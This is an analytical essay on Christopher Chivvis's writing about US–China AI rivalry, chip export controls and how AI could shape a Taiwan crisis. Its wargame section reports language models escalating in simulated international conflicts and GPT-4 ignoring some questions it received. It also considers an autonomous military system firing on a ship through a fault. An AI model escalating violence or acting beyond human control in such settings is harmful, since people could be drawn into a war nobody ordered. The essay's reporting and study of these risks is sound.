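# Christopher Chivvis on US–China AI Competition and Talks on AI Risk

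## Chivvis's work and the idea of coexistence with China

Christopher S. Chivvis is a US foreign-policy strategist who directs the American Statecraft Program at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington. According to his official Carnegie biography, *Christopher S. Chivvis*, he came there from the National Intelligence Council, where he was the US national intelligence officer for Europe. Earlier he was deputy head of the international security program at the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, and worked in the Defense Department. He holds a PhD from Johns Hopkins, where he teaches international history and US foreign policy, and has written three scholarly books. He is not an AI specialist, and his listed areas of expertise, which include Western Europe, political reform and military affairs, cover neither AI nor China. He relies on other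 people's technical judgement when he writes about chips or models, while his own expertise is in how rival states behave toward each other.

Chivvis's views on AI come from his broader argument about China. He argues that the United States and China are in a strategic competition, a continuing contest for relative advantage that stays short of war and has no agreed end point, and that neither can defeat the other without suffering unbearable harm itself. He therefore thinks the sensible aim is coexistence, meaning a continuing rivalry that both governments manage without fighting. AI matters to this argument because it is a source of national power worth competing over, could cause misjudgement in a crisis, and poses a danger that the two governments might have reason to discuss.

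### The four texts

Chivvis has not written much about AI, and the four relevant texts are of very different kinds. The earliest is a short article from June 2024, *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh 2024). It describes a workshop in which technology and regional experts worked through an imagined Chinese blockade of Taiwan. Jennifer Kavanagh was a senior fellow in the same Carnegie program as Chivvis. They don't say how many people took part or describe a formal procedure, so the article can show which problems the experts noticed, but not how often real officials would run into them.

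Chivvis set out his own position most fully that October in *U.S.-China Relations for the 2030s* (Chivvis, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024), which sketches what a calmer relationship might look like a decade on. The volume has fourteen authors, but Chivvis alone wrote the introduction and opening chapter. He says the volume does not try to predict anything, and his co-author Evan Medeiros, a China scholar, lays out five scenarios that range from joint management of the world to war. The chapter is good evidence of what Chivvis thinks is possible and desirable, but not of what he thinks is likely. It mentions AI only in passing.

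In the November 2025 podcast *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race*, Chivvis and Kahl (2025) discuss what competing with China over AI means in practice. Chivvis hosts the series, and his guest, Colin Kahl, is a Stanford professor who was the Pentagon's policy chief under President Joe Biden. Kahl makes nearly all the technical claims. Chivvis mostly asks questions, some of which plainly imply a view. He presses Kahl on whether the risks of AI are "an argument for trying to take it slowly", but he doesn't propose this as a policy.

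The longest text is *Implementing the Biden Administration's China Strategy*, a Carnegie Endowment report from March 2026 that Chivvis wrote with Senkai Hsia, a graduate student at Oxford and former Carnegie research assistant. They interviewed thirty-three former Biden administration officials and checked the accounts against public statements by US and Chinese officials, press reporting and secondary sources. They keep their own judgements mainly to the final chapter. They acknowledge that their interviewees may have been flattering themselves, and that nobody outside China has the internal records that would show how Beijing read American policy. The report is strong evidence of what Biden's officials thought they were doing, but weaker evidence of whether the policy worked, since all thirty-three had a stake in the answer. That is a reason for caution about its verdict that the record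 was "positive overall".

### The coexistence scenario

In his chapter of the Chivvis and colleagues volume, Chivvis worries that when states expect war, the steps they take to protect themselves often make it more likely. He believes Washington and Beijing are already in such a spiral, and that policymakers will not get out of it unless they can imagine a better relationship. He therefore describes a tolerable relationship in the mid-2030s and what would be needed to sustain it.

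Coexistence first requires rough economic parity. If China pulled far ahead, Chivvis thinks, it could make a realistic bid for worldwide dominance, and a settlement would become nearly impossible. He doubts China will gain such a lead. In 2024 the International Monetary Fund expected Chinese growth to slow from five percent that year to a little over three percent in 2029. At such rates China would probably overtake the United States economically by 2050, but by only about 15 percent, and it would have a much larger population to provide for. Trade between the two countries would help to keep the peace, because a Chinese government that depends on Western markets has more to lose from invading or blockading Taiwan. Chivvis does not consider trade a requirement, though, since the United States and the Soviet Union coexisted while trading far less.

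Chivvis expects friction over technology to last. By 2024 the Biden administration had imposed broad export controls, which are government limits on selling listed goods or technology abroad. These controls mainly covered advanced chips and the tools for making them, and they restrict access to compute, the processing power developers need to train and run AI models. Chivvis expects Washington to introduce new controls more slowly as each one adds less security, and he hopes Beijing will come to treat the existing ones as a normal precaution between rivals.

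Chivvis says the military balance in East Asia is the hardest part. He sees little Chinese threat to American power globally, because in 2024 China had one military base outside Asia, in Djibouti, and would need decades to build a worldwide network. He sees a greater threat near China's coast, where he wants deterrence strong enough that neither side sees anything to gain from starting a war. He expects new American bombers, submarines and missiles, tougher bases, and better Japanese, Australian and Taiwanese forces to bring about something like parity by the mid-2030s. He also sees a benefit in China's plan to have 1,500 operational nuclear warheads by 2035, reasoning that a government confident its arsenal would survive a first strike has more to gain from arms talks.

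This is the weakest step in the chapter. The forces that Chivvis counts on to steady the balance are nearly all American or allied, and a Chinese planner could see the same list as a reason to build more. In the Carnegie Endowment report, he and Hsia take a better approach by asking how much force is enough. They fault Biden's Pentagon for seeking all the capability it could get. They argue that the United States and its allies need to be able to do serious damage to an invasion fleet, keep key bases working under attack, and deny Beijing any confidence in a short, decisive war, but that going much further invites an arms race. They don't quantify how much force would be sufficient, which leaves most of their disagreement with the Pentagon unresolved.

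In addition to parity, Chivvis proposes a bargain. The United States would accept that China will keep growing, while still working to balance its power in the region. China would show that it can be content without global pre-eminence, settling for near equality in East Asia and a larger role in the world. Both would compete to get richer without trying to damage each other. Beijing would keep its claim to Taiwan and not renounce force, but it would stop escalating its efforts to change the island's status by force.

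A single collision at sea could end a bargain like this, so Chivvis adds what he calls scaffolding: arms control, procedures for handling military crises, and cooperation on a few shared problems such as climate change, global health and norms for the use of AI. Building it requires official talks between governments, known as track 1. Experts outside government hold unofficial (track 2) talks alongside these, where people can try out ideas but cannot commit a state to anything. Chivvis admits that leaders in either capital might reject the arrangement as too small for their ambitions.

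### Détente, and the problem of Taiwan

His precedent is détente, the easing of tension between the United States and the Soviet Union in the late 1960s and 1970s. In the Chivvis and colleagues volume, he attributes it to circumstances that pushed both sides toward it. The Soviet Union had caught up in nuclear weapons, and the Cuban Missile Crisis had shown how close a catastrophe could come. Americans were tired of the war in Vietnam. West Germany had begun its own opening to Moscow, and President Richard Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger wanted to regain the lead. Soviet leaders wanted legitimacy and could now negotiate as equals. Détente produced a set of agreed principles, treaties on missile defences and nuclear weapons, and trade deals that sent American grain to the Soviet Union.

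Chivvis concedes that another circumstance that mattered in the Cold War is missing today. By the late 1960s, the line between the blocs in Europe had stopped moving, and Washington and Moscow basically agreed on the status quo. Washington and Beijing do not agree on the status quo in East Asia, especially over Taiwan. Americans mostly see it there as territorial and think China is threatening to change it by force. Chinese leaders see it as political and think the island is drifting toward permanent separation with American encouragement. Each government can therefore sincerely believe that it is defending the status quo and that the other is overturning it.

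Chivvis calls the two sides' different definitions of the status quo over Taiwan "a significant obstacle", which seems too mild. Arms control in the 1970s rested on a dividing line in Europe that Washington and Moscow had both come to accept. Without such a line, a step that one side takes to preserve the status quo looks to the other like an attempt to change it. Chivvis recommends that Washington reassure Beijing by avoiding statements that imply support for Taiwan's independence, and perhaps by again criticising Taiwan in public when it moves toward independence. He rules out a grand bargain that would give Beijing reunification, because it has no political support in the United States and might embolden China elsewhere. Reassurance could reduce tension, but it would not bring the two sides' definitions of the status quo any closer.

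Others think the precedent itself is bad. Pottinger and Gallagher (2024) argue in the *Foreign Affairs* essay *No Substitute for Victory* that détente failed and that Biden was repeating it. Matt Pottinger was deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration; Mike Gallagher, a Republican, chaired the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. They say Moscow used détente to build up its forces and aid communists in Angola and elsewhere, then backed thousands of Cuban soldiers in the Horn of Africa and invaded Afghanistan. They argue that the Cold War turned in the United States' favor when President Ronald Reagan set out to win it.

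Chivvis considers the dismissal of détente superficial history. He thinks détente lowered the threat of war through the 1970s and prepared the ground for the Cold War's peaceful end. The disagreement is partly about détente's purpose. Soviet conduct in Africa is strong evidence that the policy failed if it was meant to restrain Moscow everywhere, but much weaker evidence if it was meant to prevent a nuclear war. Still, the superpowers also avoided war with each other in the 1950s and 1980s, so the peace of the 1970s is weak evidence that détente worked.

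### Competition without a final victory

By 2025 Chivvis was making the point about endings more sharply. In the Chivvis and Kahl podcast, he told Kahl that Americans are used to contests they expect to win outright, such as the Cold War, Iraq, Afghanistan and the fight against al-Qaeda. Competition with China is different, he said, and "there's not an end game because China's not going anywhere." He framed this as a question, but said it was what mattered to him about the word competition. Kahl agreed that competition is "more verb than outcome" and added that Washington's consensus on competing hides a lack of agreement on what the end state should be.

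Kahl then named Pottinger as a dissenter. He said Pottinger has written that the goal should be the one the diplomat George Kennan set for the Cold War, which Kahl summed up as bottling up the communist adversary and waiting for it to collapse. Kahl thinks this is infeasible and probably reckless. Chivvis said only that a collapse would certainly not come "any time soon."

Pottinger's text supports Kahl's account of the goal more than his account of how to reach it. Pottinger and Gallagher want a China "free from communist dictatorship", call this the only workable goal, and name Kennan among their models. But they rule out "forcible regime change, subversion, or war", and they complained in The Washington Post's *The high cost of failing to contain China* (2024) that a critic had ignored this. Part of their definition of winning is that China's rulers give up trying to prevail over the United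 States and its friends, which requires no collapse. Rather than simply wait, they would raise US defence spending from about three percent of GDP to four or five, cut China off from Western technology, and hold out for a Chinese leader more like Mikhail Gorbachev, with whom Reagan eventually made deals.

They also make the fair complaint that the term "managed competition" describes a method but not a goal. This applies less to Chivvis than to Biden's officials, because his 2024 chapter does describe a goal, which is a balance that both sides can live with and neither side wins.

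The two camps disagree about how Beijing would respond to pressure. In a reply to Pottinger and Gallagher that appears in ChinaTalk's *What’s the Endgame for US-China?*, Rush Doshi, who had recently left Biden's National Security Council, argued that a Chinese leadership convinced that Washington wanted total victory would have little reason to hold back. He added that the end of communist rule in Russia had eventually produced Vladimir Putin. Pottinger and Gallagher responded by citing the historian Richard Pipes, a Reagan adviser, who held that communist regimes grow less aggressive when they are failing and worried, not when they feel secure.

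Some of the history in Chivvis and Hsia's Carnegie Endowment report fits Pipes's view rather well. They say Beijing was aggressive early in Biden's term, when it believed America was in decline, but softened once its economy slowed and its neighbours pushed back. They argue, however, that Biden's diplomats made good use of those conditions, and they credit the diplomacy with better military crisis management and more serious Chinese efforts against fentanyl. The two explanations are compatible. A weaker China may well be easier to deal with, but that does not address Doshi's worry about a government that thinks its survival is at stake.

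Chivvis and Hsia conclude that Beijing "almost certainly" accepted competition without dominance as the frame for the relationship, at least while Biden was president, because diplomacy was calmer in his last two years. But a Chinese leadership that had not accepted this, and was only waiting for more favorable conditions, would have behaved in much the same way.

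## Technology competition and export controls

Chivvis attributes the lasting US–China friction over technology to the economic and military power that AI, biotechnology and quantum computing bring. But in his chapter of the volume by Chivvis and colleagues, he argues that the friction could ease by the 2030s. His idea of coexistence depends heavily on that easing, because export controls are the United States' most open attempt to hold China back.

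### Why Chivvis expects controls to slow

Chivvis regards export controls as normal state behavior. The United States restricted exports throughout the Cold War and afterwards, and it often keeps its most advanced technology even from close allies. He therefore thinks Beijing should be able to live with some limits without treating them as an unfair attack on Chinese growth.

He then argues that controls can delay China but cannot cut it off from technology. Technological knowledge grows out of scientific research, and Chinese research has improved a great deal in a decade, especially in applied fields that matter for the economy and the military. As China becomes able to make more for itself, Washington gains less security by refusing to sell. New controls would also have to cover technologies less vital than the ones Washington already restricts, and at some point another restriction stops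 being worth the trouble. He therefore predicts that the pace of new controls will slow over the next decade and that the friction they cause will ease.

Chivvis also warns against lengthening the list of restricted technologies. The Biden administration had promised to keep it short, but pressure to expand it was growing. As the list grows, China's complaint that Washington is out to undercut its economy becomes more credible, and Beijing becomes more likely to retaliate. This is a separate reason for restraint that would apply even if each new control still added a good deal of security.

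The claim about diminishing returns applies well to a technology that stands still, but less well to chips, which keep improving. If China will be able to build a certain machine in five years, refusing to sell it is worth less each year. But by the time China can match the best chip of 2022, American firms are selling something several times better, and withholding the new chip may be worth as much as withholding the old one was. Controls on chipmaking tools are also a problem for the argument, because they slow the growth in Chinese capacity that is supposed to make controls pointless. Chivvis's 2024 chapter addresses neither problem.

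### The verdict on Biden's controls

The March 2026 Carnegie Endowment report by Chivvis and Hsia describes the Biden administration's reasoning on export controls. The technology staff of the National Security Council believed that AI capability rises exponentially with computing power. If so, a small early restriction would have large effects later, and speed mattered. They had settled on an approach by the summer of 2021, but arguments inside the government and industry lobbying delayed the first controls until October 2022. Those controls limited China's ability to buy or make advanced chips and to run supercomputers. A year later, the Commerce Department extended them to many more kinds of chips, including powerful gaming chips.

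Biden's officials also changed the goal of export controls. Washington had previously tried to keep China about two generations behind in chips, but now it aimed to make the American lead as large as possible. Officials reasoned that a fixed lead guaranteed very little, because a developer that can bear the extra cost and electricity use can connect enough older chips to match the newest ones for training a model.

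Chivvis and Hsia judge the theory behind this "strategically coherent, but not the whole picture". They say restrictions buy time but do nothing to strengthen the American economy, so they emphasize the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which provided roughly $52 billion for making chips in the United States. They credit Biden with a coherent framework, where the first Trump administration had been inconsistent, and think steady diplomacy softened Beijing's reaction. They also report that "small yard, high fence", the administration's slogan for keeping controls narrow but strict, was so vague that officials disagreed about what it meant, and such vagueness allows a short list of controls to grow.

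Chivvis and Hsia fault the Biden administration for moving too slowly to reduce American dependence on Chinese minerals. When the administration kept adding restrictions after the November 2024 election, China answered by restricting exports of critical minerals. Chivvis had predicted this kind of reprisal a few weeks earlier. He and Hsia think Beijing meant the move as a warning to the incoming Trump administration.

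Chivvis and Hsia ask how large a lead the Pentagon needs, but they never ask the same about chips, even though Biden's officials were pursuing an equally open-ended lead there. The cases may differ, since a lead in chips doesn't involve placing missiles near another country's coast. But Chivvis's 2024 argument implies that at some point a larger lead isn't worth the quarrel it causes, and the 2026 report doesn't indicate where that point might be.

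### What competing on AI involves

In his November 2025 podcast with Kahl, Chivvis proposed that competition with China on AI has at least three dimensions. The first is innovation, or staying ahead on the latest technology. The second is economic integration, or using AI to make a country more productive. The third is diffusion, the spread of one country's AI models, chips and data centres to other countries. Kahl largely agreed. He added the adoption of AI by governments, particularly their militaries, and a race to the bottom on safety that both countries ought to avoid.

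Kahl thought the United States was clearly ahead only in innovation. On integration, he pointed out that China installed about 300,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than the rest of the world combined, while the United States installed about 35,000. He feared that American companies would build the best models while China turned AI into factory output. Export controls on the chips that train large models would probably do little to prevent that.

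Chivvis asked Kahl why it matters whether a country such as Nigeria builds on American or Chinese AI. Kahl cited both influence and what comes with the technology. Chinese models avoid or distort topics such as Tiananmen Square and Taiwan, and Chinese "smart city" systems have often helped governments watch their citizens. He also thinks China has a better way of selling to poor countries. American firms go where the customers are, whereas Beijing will subsidise a package of adequate models and chips and add the roads, ports and power stations that a data centre needs. Kahl wanted Washington to use development finance to compete in places the market would neglect.

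Chivvis then objected that the United States might strengthen an authoritarian state by supplying it with the best AI available. Kahl conceded that it could. Authoritarian governments depend partly on performance for their legitimacy, so AI that improves public services might help them last. If suppliers fail to enforce their terms of service, those governments could also use American tools for propaganda or surveillance. Kahl was still more worried about Chinese systems. That makes American exports the lesser evil, but it doesn't resolve Chivvis's objection. The problem is also a practical one, because Kahl named the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia among the countries where he expected the most investment.

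The three dimensions were a suggestion to a guest in the podcast, but Chivvis and Hsia adopt much the same scheme in the Carnegie Endowment report. They argue that American influence grows as other countries come to rely on American AI, which creates pressure to speed up both development and exports. They also warn that lax regulation could let frontier technology leak to China or allow dangerous uses of AI. They call this a major dilemma and do not resolve it.

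### Threat inflation and the compute gap

Chivvis stated his own view most directly in the Chivvis and Kahl podcast, when he brought up Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. According to Chivvis, Huang had said that the United States would lose the AI race with China if it did not lift its regulations on AI. Chivvis called this "fairly self-interested". He said he was concerned about threat inflation, or overstating a danger, and worried that an exaggerated fear of China's progress would lead Americans to loosen their own AI rules and later regret it. He added that he did not deny the competition was real.

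Kahl replied with figures as of November 2025. About 75 percent of the world's high-end AI compute was in the United States or run by American cloud companies, against about 15 percent for China. Huawei was China's main rival to Nvidia, and its best chip was 60 to 70 percent as good as Nvidia's 2022 H100. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips were two to four times better than the H100. Huawei would make several hundred thousand of its chips that year, while Nvidia would ship 7 million. Even if Huawei made half a million, its output would equal at most 350,000 H100s.

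Kahl did not expect Huawei to close the gap soon because of two export controls. Huawei could not buy extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest chip features and are made only by the Dutch company ASML. It also faced limits on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need to hold large models. Kahl said, "To my mind, that actually gives us time."

These numbers refute the claim that Huawei was about to overtake Nvidia. They don't show whether regulation would slow American AI companies, which was Huang's point as Chivvis described it, but they suggest that the United States could tolerate some delay. Kahl also observed that people who say China is close behind tend to accuse others of inflating AI's catastrophic risks, so both sides can be accused of exaggerating a threat.

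He estimated that the best Chinese AI models were about six months behind the best American ones, and said that a year or two earlier he would have put the gap at one to two years. So the United States' lead of several years in chips had given it a lead of only a few months in models. This is good evidence for Chivvis's claim that controls only delay China, and it suggests that the delay may be fairly short.

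### The case for tighter controls, and the case against

Supporters of tighter export controls mostly accept that the controls only delay China, but they think the delay is very valuable. If an advantage in compute compounds, as Biden's technology staff believed, a country that falls behind keeps falling further behind, and Washington should close every loophole it can find in the controls.

Evidence from 2026 supports them on chips. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that Huawei will produce roughly 25 times less total compute than Nvidia. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to improve substantially by 2030 but think it unlikely to catch up, because export controls block its most important ways of expanding. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to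 study a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is one of China's largest AI data centres. They put its computing capacity at about 7 percent of that of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028. This comparison covers only two sites, but it is still hard to reconcile with the 2024 argument. Four years after the first controls, Chinese chipmaking has not grown enough to make them redundant.

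The case is weaker on what the compute lead achieves. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) reported in November 2026 that Chinese models may fall as much as nine months behind. Ahmed gave export controls as one cause and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one) as another. Kahl's figure a year earlier was six months, which suggests that China is no longer catching up, but a nine-month gap is not the runaway lead that the compounding theory would predict. Whether nine months is decisive depends on whether the leading country could use that time to do something the other could not later undo.

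The opposing argument is that broad controls harm the United States more than they help it. Chivvis and Hsia found its most serious advocates in Biden's Treasury Department, under Secretary Janet Yellen. According to the Carnegie Endowment report, Treasury officials expected China to catch up whatever Washington did. They wanted to keep China dependent on American technology for longer, which would give the United States leverage in later negotiations over AI. Cutting China off would push it to build its own chip industry, and the United States might then face a rival that was about as capable and no longer needed anything from it. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, leaned toward the same view.

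Chipmakers were more worried about lost sales. One official described the lobbying by Nvidia and others as a "scorched-earth campaign". Chivvis and Hsia call the industry's warnings "dubious", because demand for advanced chips was booming elsewhere and the world's factories had limited capacity. Their argument is reasonable, since chipmakers could sell elsewhere any chip they didn't sell to China, but they don't estimate the lost sales.

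It doesn't answer the Treasury's argument, which had little to do with revenue. Biden's team gave a different answer to that argument, saying that Xi Jinping was already trying to replace American technology, so China would not stay dependent on it anyway. They also relied on research showing that China would struggle to build its own chipmaking equipment. The Epoch AI estimates support that research so far, but the Treasury's forecast was about the longer run, and Huawei could still prove it right in the 2030s.

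### Have new controls slowed?

They have not, at least not in the way Chivvis expected. His chapter appeared in October 2024, during a rush of new restrictions. Later that month, the Treasury issued final limits on American investment in Chinese chips, quantum technology and AI, and the restrictions on high-bandwidth memory followed. After Kamala Harris lost the presidential election, some Biden officials felt freer to act, which one of them told Chivvis and Hsia was a little "like a child pushing buttons in the elevator." The officials thought Beijing would save its retaliation for Trump.

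The most ambitious measure was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule would have created a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. It would also have restricted exports of some model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model.

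Trump then loosened the controls. In May 2025 his Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. The administration later allowed Nvidia to sell China two advanced chips, the H20 and then the more powerful H200, but promised to hold back the Blackwell chips unless Nvidia altered them. Chivvis had expected Washington to ease off once further controls added little security. In the Carnegie Endowment report, he and Hsia instead conclude that restrictions under Trump are negotiable, and that trade talks are one motive for easing them.

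In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened controls again, this time on remote access, where a Chinese company rents American chips in a third country instead of importing them. According to Morrison Foerster, the new rule requires an exporter to get a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide significant compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of computing speed, which is equivalent to about 760 H100s. Operators cannot avoid the threshold by splitting the work among linked data centres. Those that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception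 for American companies there.

Under Biden the Treasury had been the most vocal opponent of tough controls, but its position had evidently changed by then. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls. Renting chips was arguably the same dependence the Treasury had once wanted to preserve, because Washington can cut off access to a rented chip but can't recall one that a company has sold.

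ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report citing the South China Morning Post, puts China's remote access to foreign cloud computing at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. On Kahl's figures, that is several times what Huawei produced in 2025. If the Commerce Department enforces the rule strictly, this late addition could deny China more compute than its leading chip designer makes in a year, so the return on added controls would be increasing rather than diminishing.

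Chivvis has a partial defence. The Commerce Department presents the rule as a way to stop companies from evading existing limits, and the same document formally scraps most of the Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights. If his prediction was about new kinds of technology, it has been more accurate, since the recent effort has mainly gone into making the chip controls work. He was also writing about a decade, and only two years have passed. But he hoped for less friction, and a Chinese company that loses its rented chips is unlikely to care whether the rule was new or only closed a loophole. Morrison Foerster describes the trend since October 2022 as a progressive expansion, "albeit in fits and starts", which seems the fairest summary.

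China also controls technology exports. In August 2020 it added several AI technologies, including personalised recommendation, to its list of technologies that companies may export only with a government licence. The first Trump administration was then pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, and the change gave Beijing a say over whether the sale could include the app's recommendation algorithm.

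Beijing guards its own advanced technology, so it can't easily call the practice unnatural. This supports the first step in Chivvis's argument, but it doesn't show that Beijing accepts American controls. Kahl had the impression that Chinese officials wanted those controls lifted before they would discuss AI risk. They would have little reason to want this if they saw the controls as a normal precaution.

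## How AI could affect a crisis over Taiwan or the South China Sea

Export controls may slow Chinese AI, but both countries would probably have capable systems in any clash over Taiwan. Chivvis and Kavanagh used their workshop on a Chinese blockade of the island to explore how such systems would affect the officials handling the crisis. They offered the experts a hypothetical AI assistant that could suggest military actions and explain their likely consequences.

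They don't mention a second group that handled the same blockade without AI, so we can't tell whether AI changed anyone's decisions. The assistant was also imaginary, and people may treat advice from a real one differently. An exercise like this can still reveal how people reason. An article in War on the Rocks, a national security website, argues that wargames are valuable for showing how and why players make decisions, as well as what they decide, especially when a game is played only once or twice. Other researchers have tested several of the effects that came up in the workshop.

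### Does AI speed up decisions?

Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, argued in November 2023 that AI could make commanders' decisions faster, better and more accurate.

The workshop suggested that AI could slow decisions down. When Chivvis and Kavanagh offered the AI assistant, the experts immediately wanted to know how it worked and why it recommended what it did. They also wanted to compare its advice with that of the human specialists in the room. They had to decide whether to trust the AI as well, and they had more material to check.

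Fakes would give officials more to check. In the scenario, a false video showed Chinese security forces arresting Taiwan's president. Officials would have to work out whether it was real while the public and Congress were already demanding a tougher response, and proof that it was false might come too late to calm anyone. Chivvis and Kavanagh treat this mainly as a cause of delay, but public anger could just as easily push a president to act before anyone had checked the video.

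An AI adviser might add to that pressure. *The Prompt War* (2025) describes an experiment in which AI played a national leader deciding whether to intervene abroad. Domestic support and the chance of victory influenced its choice most. If an adviser gave public support that much weight, a fake video could sway its recommendation too.

Hicks's view has since gained support from real wars. The US military struck more than 13,000 targets in its 2026 war with Iran. According to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), the military used AI to combine intelligence, rank targets and assemble strike packages. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites reporting that the Pentagon's Maven system gave senior commanders, within minutes, information that used to take hours or days.

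But those commanders were already fighting. The officials in the blockade scenario had to decide whether to fight, which depended on what China intended. Faster targeting does little to clarify China's intentions, so Hicks's view of commanders and the workshop's conclusion about the White House could both be right.

Whyte, a researcher at the VCU Wilder School in Virginia, ran two large simulations with military and policy professionals that help show when AI causes delay. He compared crises with no AI, with AI as a decision aid, and with AI that had authority to act alone. Participants hesitated, felt less certain and asked for more intelligence when AI was in charge. When it was only a tactical aid, they behaved much as people do in a traditional crisis. This suggests that the workshop's experts may have been unusually wary of an assistant that only gave advice, although theirs advised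 on much larger questions than a tactical aid would.

### Groupthink and trust in the machine

Chivvis and Kavanagh think AI could disrupt groupthink or make it worse. An assistant could argue against the plan everyone favours or bring up options tired officials have missed. It could also counter their tendency to fixate on whatever they heard first or most recently. But if the group believes the AI is nearly infallible, its members may all accept the AI's answer. One expert compared having an AI in the meeting to having Henry Kissinger there, and a junior intelligence analyst might well hesitate to contradict either.

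A wargame held at George Mason University in December 2023 offers some support for the hopeful view. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes the scenario, in which an American destroyer breaks down in the Taiwan Strait and Chinese forces stop other ships from helping it. People made up one US crisis committee, while GPT-4, an OpenAI model of the time, played every member of the other. GPT-4 suggested evacuation plans, humanitarian aid and a public communications campaign, none of which the human committee had considered. The human players said afterwards that they would probably have considered such ideas, and often adopted them, if staff or an AI had raised them. But GPT-4 ignored some of the questions it received.

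The human committee threatened force, used offensive cyber operations and escorted ships through the strait, while GPT-4 mostly tried to reduce tensions. The team playing China backed down when it faced the humans, but when it faced GPT-4 it attacked Kinmen and Matsu, islands that Taiwan holds near the Chinese coast, in preparation for an invasion.

A single game is limited evidence that a cautious AI invites attack. In this one, Americans played China, and the China team was not fully separated from the human committee's discussions. Jaffer and Jones acknowledge these limits.

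Other tests from the period found the opposite tendency. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarises a 2024 experiment in which language models ran eight imaginary countries. All five models tested escalated to some degree, even from a neutral start and with peaceful options available. According to the same summary, language models often respond more aggressively than people in military simulations. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared 107 national security experts with players simulated by language models in a fictional US–China crisis.

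How cautious or aggressive an AI is therefore seems to depend heavily on the set-up. GPT-4 faced a human opponent, while the models in the eight-country experiment faced each other. All of these models are long out of date, so the results are poor evidence of how a 2026 system would behave.

People's trust in AI may change more slowly. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, a test in which they had seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. The cadets could then change their answers after receiving advice, sometimes wrong, that supposedly came from either an AI or a human analyst. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 young, university-educated members of the public who had taken the same test in 2022.

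The cadets changed their answers only about half as often as the public did. They were nearly twice as likely to change them if they were told the adviser had been extensively tested, and whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that military education can teach people how far to trust AI, which supports Chivvis and Kavanagh's call for training. But the cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 percent right in the practice rounds. The public got 52 percent right, about what guessing would produce, so they had more reason to take advice.

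The test also resembles a radar operator's job more than a presidential adviser's, because each aircraft has a correct identification. Even so, an operator's mistake can start a crisis. Kahn and colleagues recall that in 1988 the combat system on an American cruiser, the USS Vincennes, correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down. Training people only to be more suspicious of machines would not prevent such a mistake.

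The choice of system matters too, because an AI adviser reflects the assumptions of whoever builds it. Chivvis and Kavanagh expect the agencies with the most money to build the best systems. If the Pentagon has the best system, military views could carry more weight in a crisis, and the State Department's views less, without anyone deciding that they should.

### From a malfunction to retaliation

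In the most dangerous possibility in Chivvis and Kavanagh's article, the United States receives intelligence that China is letting an AI make some of its decisions without human involvement. Beijing might do this deliberately and let Washington know, because its threat is more believable if a machine will escalate automatically and Chinese leaders cannot lose their nerve.

Suppose a Chinese system enforcing the blockade then fires on an American ship because of a software fault. Officials in Washington would not know whether a person had ordered the attack, the system had worked as designed, or something had gone wrong. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued that people tend to see other states' actions as more coordinated and intentional than they are. Chivvis and Kavanagh think overconfidence in AI would strengthen this tendency, so officials would probably assume that Beijing had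 designed the system to behave that way. If they retaliated, Chinese leaders, who had ordered no attack, would think the United States had struck first.

Beijing would find it hard to explain the mistake. After advertising the system as certain to carry out China's threats, it would have to persuade Washington that the system had done something nobody wanted. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues more generally that trust between states suffers badly when a government cannot explain a failure or guarantee that there won't be another.

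Chivvis and Kavanagh say an experiment confirmed their point about retaliation. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Algorithms and Influence: Artificial Intelligence and Crisis Decision-Making*, ran two survey experiments with American national security experts. The experts thought an accident that killed American troops deserved retaliation more if it involved a rival's AI-enabled weapon than if it involved only human operators.

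The experts were judging an accident, so the result shows that they forgive machines less readily than they forgive people. The workshop scenario is slightly different, since it requires officials to mistake a machine's error for a deliberate attack. The experts' reaction is in a way more worrying, because if officials want to retaliate for something they know was an accident, even a convincing explanation from Beijing might not stop them.

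Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg also found that the experts were less likely to take military action when AI, rather than humans, had analysed the intelligence. Chivvis and Kavanagh leave this finding out. AI might therefore make Americans slower to start a fight but quicker to respond to a Chinese accident.

Whether an incident escalates depends largely on whether anyone dies. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, argues that drones can limit escalation in ways that crewed aircraft cannot. Boston University's *The Remote Revolution* reports that in his wargames with senior officers, no team proposed retaliatory strikes after an enemy shot down a drone, while every team retaliated when a crewed aircraft was shot down. If a malfunctioning Chinese system destroyed an American drone, the incident might therefore not lead to war.

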